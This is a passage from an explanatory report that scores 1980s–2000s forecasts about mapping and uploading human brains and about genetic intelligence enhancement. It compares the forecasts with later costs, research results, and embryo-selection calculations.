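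Merkle's proposal to photograph the face of the block before each cut did better. He intended the photographs as a guide for correcting the distortion that slicing causes. From 2004, laboratories began using microscopes that photograph only the block face and then shave it away, so they do not need to image the slices. Microscopes of this type produced the zebra finch and male fly images. The fly team still had to divide the tissue into slabs first, and a generative AI model filled in the narrow gaps between them so that the joins would not disrupt the tracing software.

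Merkle was nearly right about the price of computing. His reference chip cost $406 and performed 320 million multiply-and-add operations a second. In September 2009 AMD launched a $379 graphics card that could do about 1.4 trillion. The card performed 4,500 times as many operations per dollar as the chip. Merkle had assumed 10,000 times as many, so his computing bill in 2009 would have been about $75 million instead of $34 million.

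Merkle assumed 10,000 operations per voxel, but the neural networks that now trace neurons need at least ten times that many and often process the same voxel repeatedly. A recent estimate puts the cost of aligning and tracing one mouse brain at $800 million. Merkle allowed $34 million for a human brain, which has 2,700 times the volume. The newer estimate may include costs that he counted separately, but these could explain only a small part of the difference.

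Imaging has also remained far more expensive than Merkle expected. His 1,000 microscopes would have scanned a cubic millimetre for about $370. The corresponding estimate for a mouse brain, which is 500 cubic millimetres, is $300 million, or $600,000 per cubic millimetre. Merkle based the number of microscopes on the strength of their beams, but each would also have had to record 41 billion image points a second, and no laboratory has built a microscope that fast.

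### Proofreading

Merkle's most serious mistake was to list the software as "close" to the state of the art. He reasoned that because people can trace neurons by eye, a computer would eventually be able to do so too. He admitted that he could not tell from this argument whether it would take a few years or a few centuries, and that no one had yet traced neural tissue fully automatically. His best precedent was a program that had reconstructed a bed of capillaries. Capillaries have hollow interiors that stand out in an image, whereas nerve fibres are tightly packed and look very similar.

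Deep learning made automatic tracing practical. The zebra finch software used a flood-filling network, which starts from a point inside a neuron and processes a small block of the surrounding image. The network estimates which voxels belong to the same cell, moves to the edge of the area it has filled and repeats this until it meets membrane on every side. People train it on examples they have traced themselves.

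Software that traces neurons in brain images makes two kinds of mistake. A split breaks one neuron into pieces, so every synapse beyond the break is missing from the map. A merger joins two neurons and adds connections that neither has. Proofreaders look at the three-dimensional shapes on a screen and cut or join them to correct these mistakes.

*Scaling up connectomics*, published in 2023 by the British research charity Wellcome, estimated that manual proofreading for a whole mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time.

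A rough calculation shows how it could take so long. The mouse sample contains about four kilometres of nerve fibre per cubic millimetre. If software made one mistake every 1.1 millimetres, as it did in the zebra finch, a map of the whole mouse brain would contain about 1.8 billion mistakes. Wellcome's figure of 100,000 person-years would allow six minutes to correct each one. This is only a plausibility check, because the error rate comes from a different animal and an older program. Scaling up from the 2024 fly, which took 33 person-years to correct, gives a similar answer. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as the fly and about 6,500 times the brain volume. Scaling by neurons gives 17,000 person-years and scaling by volume gives 215,000, so Wellcome's figure falls within that range.

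Andrew Payne of E11 Bio, a non-profit developing cheaper mapping methods, converted Wellcome's estimates into a budget. The table follows his *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (2024).

| Step for one mouse brain | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | 5 years |
| Aligning the images and tracing neurons | $800 million | 2 years |
| Proofreading | $7 billion to $21 billion | 7 to 15 years |

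Payne's proofreading figures are inconsistent, because he also gives a cost of $2 billion a year, or $14 billion to $30 billion over 7 to 15 years. He says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total. His figures put the share between 86% and 96%, so proofreading is the main expense whichever ones are used.

Google Research reports that adding artificial neurons to the training data made its latest tracing system, PATHFINDER, faster and more accurate. But verifying the tracing of a fly brain still takes years of human effort.

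Brain mapping had to wait for progress in AI, though Merkle had hoped that studying the brain would help AI. He thought AI researchers were no closer to common-sense intelligence after decades of work, and suggested that studying real brains might be quicker than working out the principles of intelligence from scratch.

### Barcodes and swollen tissue

Some laboratories want to make the tissue easier to read so that tracing software makes fewer mistakes. In protein barcoding, researchers use genetic methods to make each neuron produce a random combination of marker proteins. Payne describes a system with 18 markers, each present or absent, which allows 2^18, or 262,144, combinations. When the software loses a fibre and finds several possible continuations, it can choose the one with the same barcode.

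A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so even if the combinations were spread evenly, each would occur in hundreds of neurons. These repeats are less of a problem when the software has to choose only among a few nearby fibres, as it usually does. Neurons that send fibres across the brain are harder to trace, and Payne hopes to reach millions or even billions of combinations.

Merkle suggested something very similar in 1989. He wrote that if chemists could develop a dozen or so stains of different colours, researchers might be able to "color code" individual neurons.

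Barcoding works well with expansion microscopy. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells when they add water, which pulls the tissue's molecules apart evenly and makes fine details large enough to see with a light microscope. In 2025 Mojtaba Tavakoli and colleagues showed in *Nature* that they could trace neurons and find synapses in mouse brain tissue with light microscopy alone, after swelling it about 16-fold in each direction. Light microscopes are much cheaper than electron microscopes, and Payne estimates that imaging with them costs a tenth as much. They can also show which proteins are at a synapse. Electron microscopes mostly miss this information, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider important for running a model of the brain.

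E11 Bio published its first full results in 2025. Its team combined barcodes with expansion in a piece of mouse hippocampus of about 10 million cubic microns, ten times the volume of Merkle's cube, and reported that barcodes made automatic tracing of the labelled neurons eight times more accurate. If the work fell by the same factor, more than 10,000 of Wellcome's 100,000 person-years would remain. The piece is one 50,000th of a mouse brain. Payne plans to increase the volume tenfold every year and finish a whole mouse brain by the end of 2029. Wellcome's goal, set in 2023, allows 10 to 15 years, until 2033 to 2038.

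The method is hard to use on human brains because neurons must make the barcode proteins while they are alive, so researchers have to genetically modify the animal first. They can't do this to a brain donated after death, and few living people would volunteer. Expansion works on donated tissue, but without barcodes the software would have to rely on shape and ordinary stains alone.

### What a human map would cost

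Merkle's billion dollars is 1.2 cents per neuron, or about 3 cents in today's money. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of recent zebrafish projects at roughly $100 per neuron, down from an estimated $16,500 for the worm. The human figure in the first row below is scaled up by number of neurons, and those in the other rows by brain volume.

| Basis | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per neuron, as for zebrafish | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
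| Payne's figures for electron microscopy | $8 billion to $22 billion | $22 trillion to $60 trillion |
| Payne's most hopeful long-term figure | $10 million | $27 billion |
| Merkle, 1989 | No estimate | $1 billion |

Nobody would start mapping a human brain at today's prices, and a project that large would push prices down, so the trillions show how far the methods have to improve. The third row assumes almost no human proofreading and leaves out the cost of developing the methods and buying microscopes. Even then, a human brain would cost 27 times Merkle's budget, or about ten times after adjusting for inflation.

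With a billion dollars in 2009, a project could have bought the computing power Merkle specified, but not microscopes that were fast enough or software that could trace neurons reliably. At Wellcome's rate, proofreading a human brain would take about 270 million person-years, or a year and a half of work by the entire American workforce.

### Kurzweil's scanning dates

Kurzweil's forecasts vary in their dates. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1999 that "by 2020 to 2025" people would have the resolution, speed and bandwidth to scan an entire human brain. In the same article, Kurzweil himself gave 2029 as the date for recording every detail that matters to how someone's brain processes information, and he expected this to be routine by 2040.

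Electron microscopes can show individual synapses, but they are too slow to image a whole human brain. Payne's budget allows five years to image a mouse brain, and the same equipment would need 13,500 years for a human one. Hospital scanners take minutes, but they typically resolve details of about a millimetre, and a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains some 57,000 cells.

In an interview for *The Story of the 21st Century* (Zacks, 2000), Kurzweil described another way to scan the brain, for use in living people. Robots the size of blood cells would travel through every capillary in the brain, scan the neurons from close by and communicate over a wireless network. He said that everything about the robots was already feasible except their size and cost. Technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, so he expected the robots to be feasible within 30 years.

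Three decades at that rate is a 176-fold reduction, which would shrink a robot 1.4 millimetres long to the width of a red blood cell. But in 2000 no one had a robot of that size that could scan a neuron, so there was no working device to shrink. Kurzweil also said that the scanning tip had to be right next to the neural features. Capillaries run within about 20 microns of most neurons, but that is 2,000 times the 10 nanometres that Merkle thought necessary.

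| Claim | Due | Verdict | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated analysis of a 100-micron cube (Merkle) | About 1999 | Met late, in 2018, if some errors are acceptable | 29 ÷ 10 = 2.9 |
| Wiring of a human brain for about $1 billion (Merkle) | 2009 | Missed | At least 37 ÷ 20 = 1.85 |
| Ability to scan an entire human brain (Kurzweil, as reviewed in 1999) | 2025 | Missed | At least 27 ÷ 26 = 1.0 |
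| Recording every important detail of someone's brain (Kurzweil) | 2029 | Not yet due | None yet |
| Robots that scan the brain from its capillaries (Kurzweil) | 2030 | Not yet due | None yet |

Reading Merkle's "few decades" as thirty years would lower his minimum ratio for the human brain to 1.2, but the verdict would be the same. If Wellcome's goal for the mouse is realistic, both men's ratios for the human brain will keep rising until at least the late 2030s.

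## Running a copied brain on a computer: the uploading forecasts

A complete map of a human brain would only show dead tissue. To upload a person, engineers would also have to turn the map into a working model and show that the model behaves like the original brain. Several writers in the 1980s and 1990s explained in detail how this might happen or what would follow from it, but few predicted when it would happen.

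### What the forecasters claimed

The best-known description of uploading comes from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) adapts as an article. A patient lies awake while a robot surgeon rests a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the exposed brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and pick up the pulses passing between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a thorough knowledge of how brains are built to write a program that imitates the top layer. The program gets the same inputs as the tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match the tissue's almost perfectly.

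The patient then presses a button that lets the program briefly take over from the tissue. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the layer and moves a fraction of a millimetre deeper. Eventually the skull is empty and the person is running on a computer.

The article gives dates for computers and robots but not for the operation. Three years earlier, in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), Moravec had called his proposals real possibilities "for the foreseeable future", which is too vague to score. In *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* (1994), Joe Strout, who ran a website about uploading, described the procedure as a neat idea whose complications "boggle the mind".

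In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Robin Hanson asked what uploading would do to the economy, but he gave no year for when it would happen. He supposed that computers would match the power of a human brain before programmers could write human-level AI, and that neuroscientists would learn to model small units of the brain, such as single cells. Somebody would then take a brain apart and rebuild it from those models, and anyone could copy the result like any other program. If one uploaded contract lawyer accepted low pay, copies of her could fill most of the jobs in contract law, and wages there would fall to the lowest amount she would accept. Total wealth would rise, so Hanson thought almost everyone could gain, provided they did not depend entirely on wages. He also calculated that an upload with a body 7 millimetres tall could move about 260 times faster than a person while using 16 watts.

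Hanson predicted how the economy would change if uploads came first. That prediction is conditional and remains untested, so it gets no verdict, but evidence can still bear on whether uploads will come first. He thought the scenario "rather likely", mainly because nine years in AI research had given him the impression that AI was very hard. As of 2026, nobody has uploaded even a worm, while AI systems already do some of the mathematics and writing he expected from early uploads. Uploads now look unlikely to come first.

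Kurzweil gave dates for uploading as well as for scanning. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes a 2099 in which people running as software greatly outnumber those who still think with neurons. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for successful uploading. BioEdge's *Mind the gap* later gave his date as 2045.

Some enthusiasts expected delays. In a January 1999 discussion called "Paths to Uploading" on a futurists' mailing list, the cryptographer Hal Finney pointed out that fusion, AI and space colonies had all been twenty years away since the 1950s. Players of an online forecasting game expected nanotechnology, which Moravec's surgeon would need, in the early 2020s. Finney thought it would stay twenty years away, and nothing like the surgeon's hand exists today. He also expected AI to remain a future prospect, but was more hopeful about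 biotechnology.

### Why a wiring map is not enough

Hanson compared uploading to porting software. An engineer can move a program to a new kind of computer without understanding what the program does, as long as they understand the language it was written in. The equivalent for a brain is understanding how individual neurons and synapses behave, and a wiring map leaves out most of that information.

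A synapse's sign, meaning whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, is the simplest example of information missing from a wiring diagram. Suppose neurons A and B each make ten synapses onto neuron C. If both excite C, it fires strongly when A and B are active together. If B inhibits C instead, their effects may cancel out and leave C silent. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases. An expert quoted in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* said that even for the fully mapped worm C. elegans, biologists did not know the signs of many synapses.

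A modeller also needs to know how strong each synapse is, how easily each neuron fires and how quickly it recovers. Hormones and other chemicals spread through the brain, often without passing through a synapse, and change how whole groups of neurons respond. Synapses also change with experience. Strout (1997) warned in *Directions for the Future* that without an accurate model of those changes, an upload could not form new memories or learn new skills.

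Experiments on the worm confirmed that its wiring diagram lacks important information. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton reported in *Nature* that they had activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and watched which others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often did not travel as the diagram predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance.

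Modellers therefore need recordings from living brains. They use some recordings to set the model's unknown numbers and keep others back to test whether it predicts activity it was not fitted to. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Max Schons estimates that even a fairly simple model neuron has between 100 and 10,000 adjustable numbers. At the upper end, a model of a human brain would need nearly a quadrillion.

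Observing a brain's activity may not be enough to set a model's parameters, because different models can produce the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend also switching particular neurons on or off and checking whether the model responds as the animal does. Moravec's surgeon could do both, because the original tissue was still alive and connected while the program was being adjusted. With the methods researchers actually use to map a brain, the animal is dead before its wiring can be seen.

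### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues use "simulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs but doesn't necessarily reproduce their internal causes, which an emulation must do. For example, a language model trained on a person's diary will probably make up a plausible answer when asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, whereas an emulation of the writer would remember the event or report that it could not.

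Convincing behavior is weak evidence that a model is an emulation. A tester has to put the model in new situations and check its internal activity. Even a model that reproduces the right causes of behavior may do so inaccurately, and the field has no agreed standard for how accurate an emulation must be.

Schons thinks a brain emulation needs at least the wiring, accurate neural activity, the changes that come with learning, and the influence of hormones and some non-neuronal cells. No existing model has all of these.

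### Brain models from worms to people

| Animal | Neurons | Best recordings | Examples of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | About half the neurons, for minutes | Part of the nervous system, in a simulated body that crawls towards food |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | About 80% of the brain, too slowly to catch every spike | Circuits that control eye movements and swimming |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Tens of thousands of neurons | Nearly the whole brain, with very simple neurons |
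| Mouse | 70 million | About a million neurons in the cortex | Part of the visual cortex, 230,000 neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | Tiny areas, in patients | 86 billion simple neurons with estimated wiring |

Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody has recorded any animal's whole brain in enough detail to distinguish individual neurons and spikes. They count a recording as whole-brain if it covers more than 90% of the neurons at the same time.

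In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues in Beijing published a model of 136 of the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, connected to a simulated body in simulated fluid. The simulated worm wriggles towards food much as a real worm does, but its synapses are fixed, so it can't learn.

Sceptics of uploading often cite the worm. A neuroscientist who studies it argued in MIT Technology Review that if anyone could upload a brain, it should be the worm's. Hayworth, a neuroscientist who promotes brain preservation, called this argument "incredibly misleading" in *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*. He said the worm is hard to simulate because researchers know too little about how its neurons and synapses work, and that decades of separate experiments would fill the gap. Schons adds that a crawling worm twists so much that the best recordings capture less than a third of its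 neurons.

These replies show that forty years of failure do not rule out emulation, but they do not support an early date, because anyone forecasting an early date has to account for those decades of experiments.

**Fruit fly.** The most successful whole-brain model, published by Philip Shiu and colleagues in *Nature* in 2024, uses the wiring of more than 125,000 fly neurons. Each model neuron keeps a running total of its inputs, which decays over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. All the neurons have the same settings. The number of synapses between two neurons determines how strongly one affects the other. Software had predicted from microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and the team used those predictions to label each connection as excitatory or inhibitory.

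The researchers turned on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and followed the activity through the brain to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. The team also used it to predict which neurons would trigger the feeding movement, and most of these predictions were correct when they activated the neurons with light in real flies. The model also identified a small circuit that flies use to clean their antennae.

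This is strong evidence that wiring and signs alone can explain some simple behaviour, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the brain. Feeding and grooming depend on fairly direct routes from sensation to movement, where the exact properties of each neuron may matter less. Schons notes that the researchers kept most of the virtual brain silent so it would not interfere, and that the model does not fly, socialise or learn.

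In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly body that walked, groomed itself and fed, controlled by a model based on Shiu's. It was not an emulation by the standard Schons uses, though some enthusiasts called it the first uploaded animal. Shiu's model covers the brain but not the nerve cord, which produces a fly's leg movements, so other software turned a few signals from the brain into steps. A realistic walk is therefore little evidence that the model brain is accurate. Two months later, the Allen Institute, a neuroscience institute in Seattle, still estimated that full emulations of the fly and the zebrafish were three to eight years away.

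The larval zebrafish may overtake the fly because it is transparent, which lets researchers film most of its brain at once, using neurons altered to glow when active. A group from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single fish and then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. The recordings were released in 2025 as a public test of how well models can predict the fish's brain activity. Once the wiring map is finished, modellers can check whether it improves their predictions. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

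Larger brain models are based on much less data than smaller ones. In 2025 researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute ran a model of an entire mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, on the Fugaku supercomputer. They had to estimate most of its detailed wiring from statistics.

Neuron counts are a particularly poor measure of progress at human scale. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion neurons on a cluster of 27 processors, which took 50 days to compute one second of activity. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated fewer neurons, 86 billion, but ran them on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of real speed, roughly 36,000 times faster than Izhikevich's run. The team still had to guess the connections between individual neurons, based on an MRI scan of a team member, and gave each neuron an average of only 600 synapses, which Schons puts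 at a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

Hanson assumed that 10¹⁵ instructions per second would be enough to run a brain. Schons estimates that simulating one in real time with simple neurons would take about 10¹⁹ operations per second, ten thousand times as many. Even so, he considers computing a smaller obstacle than the missing data. In large simulations, chips spend most of their time waiting for signals from other chips.

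### The Human Brain Project

The most expensive unkept promise was made after the 1990s. In July 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, told a TED audience in Oxford that a human brain could be built in a computer within ten years. His Blue Brain Project had been modelling small pieces of rat cortex since 2005.

In 2013 the European Union chose his proposal for one of its largest research programmes, the ten-year Human Brain Project. Hein (2014) wrote that the project aimed to simulate the human brain and that its budget was expected to exceed one billion euros. In July 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management. The project replaced its leadership in 2015 and shifted towards brain atlases, software and shared computing.

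The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 after spending about €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. It produced detailed maps of brain regions and personalised models that may help surgeons find where a patient's seizures begin. The personalised models treat a whole patch of brain as a single unit. Markram's group got as far as a detailed model of about 31,000 rat neurons, published in 2015.

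The project did useful work, but it did not simulate a human brain in any sense its original supporters would have accepted. It failed because nobody had the wiring data or the recordings a human model would need. Its smaller budget was not the cause, since another €400 million would not have provided that data.

| Claim | Due | Verdict | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon transfers a mind layer by layer (Moravec, 1988) | No date | Too vague to score | None |
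| Uploads multiply and wages fall (Hanson, 1994) | No date, conditional | Cannot be scored | None |
| People running as software outnumber those with neurons (Kurzweil, 1998) | 2099 | Not yet due | None yet |
| Successful uploading (Kurzweil, 2005) | End of the 2030s | Not yet due | None yet |
| A human brain built in a computer (Markram, 2009) | 2019 | Missed | At least 17 ÷ 10 = 1.7 |
| A simulated human brain (Human Brain Project, 2013) | 2023 | Missed | At least 13 ÷ 10 = 1.3 |

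### From a date to a range of dates

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. It made emulation easier to forecast by splitting it into separate problems: scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model on a computer. The difficulty of each depends on how much detail the model needs. The roadmap listed possible levels of detail, from large brain regions down to individual molecules. Experts at a workshop leaned towards modelling the detailed electrical behaviour of each neuron.

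Six years later, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned this framework into a forecast. He had a computer generate 100,000 imaginary futures. In each one, it randomly chose the level of detail required, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for the price of computing. It also chose a year within the next 30 for serious scanning research to begin, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would then take. Emulation arrived when the last of the three was ready:

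arrival = the latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

If brain emulation is possible at all, Sandberg's model gave a 50% chance of it by 2064, with the middle half of the simulated dates between 2053 and 2080. The chance of emulation before 2040 was 2.4%. With an older set of computer prices, that chance rose to 10%, but the share of simulated futures in which hardware never became good enough also rose, from 20% to 51%.

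He warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously, since they mostly combined his own guesses. The weakest guess is for scanning, which he allowed about ten years, by analogy with the human genome project, with no limit on cost. Scanning was the last obstacle in only 8% of his futures, compared with 56% for hardware.

In their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues reverse that emphasis and consider lack of data the more fundamental limit. Recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, and microscopes can now follow a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second. Following every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second, the rate Schons uses, would take 860,000 times as much capacity. If capacity kept growing a hundredfold every 17 years, researchers would reach that level in about 2075. They probably can't keep up that pace, because light scatters in tissue and electrodes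 damage it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future.

The alternative is to work out what a neuron does from its shape, connections and proteins, which researchers can examine after death. They would first learn how structure relates to activity in flies and fish, where they can measure both, and then apply those rules to larger brains. Schons calls this approach speculative. If it fails, a complete map of a human brain will not be enough to produce a working model, however cheap the map becomes.

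### Current estimates

| Source | Fly or zebrafish | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | No date found | No date found | October 2028 |
| Schons, optimistic | Three to eight years | 2030s, about $1 billion | Late 2040s, tens of billions of dollars |
| Schons, with his margin of error | No separate figure | Up to ten years later | Late 2060s to late 2090s |
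| Allen Institute, 2026 | Three to eight years | No date given | A few decades |
| Sandberg, 2014 | No date given | No date given | 50% by 2064, if possible at all |
| Kenneth Miller, 2015 | No date given | No date given | Possibly centuries |

The 2028 date comes second-hand from the forum post *Brain uploading by October 2028?* and belongs to a scenario in which AI systems take over research and speed it up enormously. Schons doubts that AI could help this much. Software can trace neurons faster, but people still have to prepare, swell, slice and photograph tissue, and chemical processes limit how fast much of that work can go. An animal experiment on learning also takes as long as the animal needs to learn.

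Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, argued the opposite in the New York Times. BioEdge quotes him as saying that nobody has a realistic estimate of how long it will take even to map a whole brain. Mapping has become cheaper since then, which weakens that point. A forecast of "centuries" is also about as hard to check as Moravec's "foreseeable future".

The estimates from Schons and the Allen Institute are not independent, because both draw on the 2025 report, which Schons helped to write. People who work on emulation also have reason to think it achievable. However, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, and no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. Schons thinks about $100 million could pay for the data needed to emulate a fly or a young fish, so a single large donor could change how soon small animals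 are emulated.

The near-term dates for a human brain also refer to something less than uploading. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the first human emulation would not have any particular person's memories or personality. Schons gives no date for copying an individual, which would require a complete scan of that person's brain and a model accurate enough to preserve what made them different from other people.

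## Smarter people through genes and drugs

In the 1990s, changing the brain through genes or drugs looked closer than uploading because neither required a map of the brain's wiring. Clinics had tested embryos made by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) for inherited diseases since 1990, and doctors had prescribed the stimulant methylphenidate (Ritalin) since the 1950s. Forecasters expected parents to choose or engineer cleverer children, and some enthusiasts thought pills were already making adults smarter.

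### What the forecasters claimed

The best-known genetic forecasts come from Lee Silver, a Princeton geneticist who published *Remaking Eden* in 1997. The magazine article *Tomorrow's Children?* retells his scene of a fertility clinic in 2050. A couple who have made dozens of embryos look at a picture showing one of them, still frozen, as a smiling teenage girl. They reject the males, compare the rest for health, appearance and temperament, and choose her.

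Silver described a darker future in Times Higher Education's *It's not the meek who will inherit* (1998). In 2350, a tenth of Americans, the "GenRich", carry laboratory-made genes and control the economy, while the "Naturals" do low-paid work. The two groups are becoming separate species. In Frontline's interview *Lee Silver*, he called this argument "very speculative" and said biologists had objected that the two groups would keep having children together, which would spread the new genes.

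Silver's near-term claims are easier to check. In the 1998 article he wrote that "within a decade" researchers would have identified all 100,000 human genes, and that "within a decade or two after that" they could work out what each one does. *Gene tinkering makes memorable mice* (Travis, 1999) reports that Silver had until recently thought genetic enhancement of intelligence was at least 25 years away, but now suspected that this estimate was "conservative", which implies a date before 2024. In *Lee Silver on cloning, biotechnology* (Princeton Weekly Bulletin, 2001), he said he expected cloned children to be born "in the next decade".

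Other writers gave timescales for testing embryos. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, reviewing Silver's book in the London Review of Books in 1998, thought that "within a decade" prospective parents would probably be offered up to a thousand tests, with "maybe a few" for traits such as doing well in academic exams. *Designer Babies* (Lemonick, Bjerklie and colleagues, 1999) said that "within a decade or two" it might be possible to screen for an enormous range of attributes, including height and body type.

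Many claims had no date. Time's *If We Have It, Do We Use It?* reported that even sceptics thought it "only a matter of time" before parents could order their children's traits, a forecast that no outcome could refute. The extropians, a mostly Californian movement that wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, called in their statement of principles for "biological and neurological augmentation" without predicting when it would be available.

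### Thousands of variants with tiny effects

Silver expected biologists to learn what each gene does and then give children the useful ones. This works for some diseases, where one faulty gene causes most of the harm. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers looked for genes with a similarly clear effect on intelligence, and for a while seemed to find some. In 2012 Christopher Chabris and colleagues rechecked 12 of the published variants in three large datasets. Only one of their 32 tests gave a positive result, about what chance alone would produce.

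Researchers made progress once they stopped guessing which genes mattered. A genome-wide association study compares people at hundreds of thousands or millions of places where human DNA commonly differs by a single letter, and checks whether people with one version score slightly higher. With so many comparisons, some differences will seem meaningful by chance, so the study has to be very large. Geneticists often used years of schooling as a substitute for intelligence because medical surveys routinely ask about it.

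In 2013 Cornelius Rietveld and colleagues found three such variants for education among about 126,000 people. Each variant explained about 0.02% of the differences in education between people, and each copy was associated with roughly one month of schooling. A study of 1.1 million people in 2018 found 1,271 variants, and one of three million people in 2022 found nearly 4,000.

Suppose a genetic variant explains 0.02% of the differences in IQ, which has a standard deviation (the typical spread of scores) of 15 points. If half of all chromosomes carry the variant, each copy adds roughly 0.3 points. Raising a child's IQ by 15 points would then take about 50 perfect edits, even if every variant were that strong and their effects simply added up. The studies also don't identify exactly what to edit, because people inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a variant linked to higher scores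 may only sit near the one that causes them.

### Choosing the best of ten embryos

Embryo selection avoids some of these problems because nobody has to know which variant is the cause. A laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and adds up the estimated effects of its variants to get a polygenic score. The parents can then pick the embryo with the highest score. If *R²* is the share of differences in IQ that the score predicts, the average gain over picking at random is:

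gain = *i* × 15 × √(*R²* ÷ 2)

Here *i* is how many standard deviations the highest of several random draws from a bell curve lies above the average. It is 1.54 for ten embryos and 1.16 for five. The formula halves *R²* because scores vary only about half as much among embryos with the same parents as among strangers.

If a score predicts 5% of the differences, the gain is √0.025 (0.158) × 15 × 1.54, or 3.6 points. Ehud Karavani and colleagues published the first thorough analysis in *Cell* in 2019 and also ran simulations on real genomes. They estimated that the average gain with the technology of the time was about 2.5 points.

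| Share of IQ differences predicted | Basis | Best of five | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Typical of scores in 2018 and 2019 | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 10% | Upper end of the independent estimates from the 1.1-million-person study | 3.9 points | 5.2 points |
| 16% | Company figure, 2025 | 4.9 points | 6.5 points |
| 33% | Estimated limit for common variants | 7.1 points | 9.4 points |

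The last row follows the essayist Gwern Branwen, who calculated an upper bound of 9 points in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. Because of the square root, a score has to predict four times as much to double the gain. Extra embryos help even less, since going from five to ten raises the gain by only a third.

The 16% figure comes from the company Herasight, which reported in 2025 that its score correlated at roughly 0.4 with cognitive ability (0.4 squared is 0.16). The Guardian reported in 2024 that another company, Heliospect, had told prospective customers that picking the best of ten embryos would add more than six IQ points. By the formula, that gain requires a score that predicts at least 13.5% of the variance in IQ. Both claims are mathematically plausible, but they come from companies that sell the screening.

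Independent research suggests the gain would be smaller. The scores work partly because parents with high-scoring genes also tend to provide more books and better schools. This doesn't help a couple choose between their embryos, which would all grow up in the same home. In 2019 Saskia Selzam and colleagues found that scores for cognitive traits predicted about 60% more strongly between families than within them. Reducing the 5.2 points in the table by a third to allow for this leaves about 3.5. The scores also work less well for people without European ancestry, who are underrepresented in the studies used to build them.

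Quillette (2025) advises couples to collect at least fifteen eggs. Many eggs fail to fertilise and others stop developing, so fifteen usually produce fewer than ten usable embryos, and the highest-scoring embryo may not lead to a birth.

Even with an average gain, the score predicts little about one child's IQ. Siblings typically differ from their family's average IQ by about 10 points in either direction, mostly for reasons the score doesn't capture. With an average gain of 3.6 points, the chosen child has about a 64% chance of being above the average for that couple's possible children, compared with 50% for a random pick. Karavani and colleagues tested the same idea with height, which is easier to predict than IQ, in 28 large families with grown-up children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of them.

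Parents can buy such tests anyway. Screening embryos for behavioural traits "is no longer speculative" in the United States, according to a September 2026 commentary in *Nature Human Behaviour* quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society. In June 2025 Nucleus began selling a service for about $6,000 that compares embryos on traits including height, eye colour and IQ. The service is fairly close to Silver's 2050 clinic, but it doesn't include a portrait of the future teenager. One critic quoted in Noema's *Optimized Offspring* called embryo selection "super crude" and said people learn more about what parents care about from watching how a prospective partner behaves than from a score.

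Peter Thompson, who runs Britain's fertility regulator, told PoliticsHome that selecting for intelligence is unlawful in the UK and that the United States has no federal regulation of it. According to an opinion piece in Live Science (2026), Germany and France also ban the practice, but loopholes exist.

The first child publicly known to have been chosen with polygenic scores was born in 2020, and her parents were selecting against disease. Children chosen for intelligence are still too young for reliable IQ tests. Even when the children are older, no family will be able to tell whether its choice worked, because nobody can know what IQ the rejected embryos would have had. Researchers would need to compare about 300 selected children with 300 similar unselected ones to detect a gain of 3.5 IQ points.

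### The first edited children

Silver correctly guessed which gene somebody would edit first. In the Frontline interview, he pointed out that about 1% of people are naturally resistant to HIV and that scientists understood the gene responsible. He imagined parents asking for the gene as a kind of vaccine.

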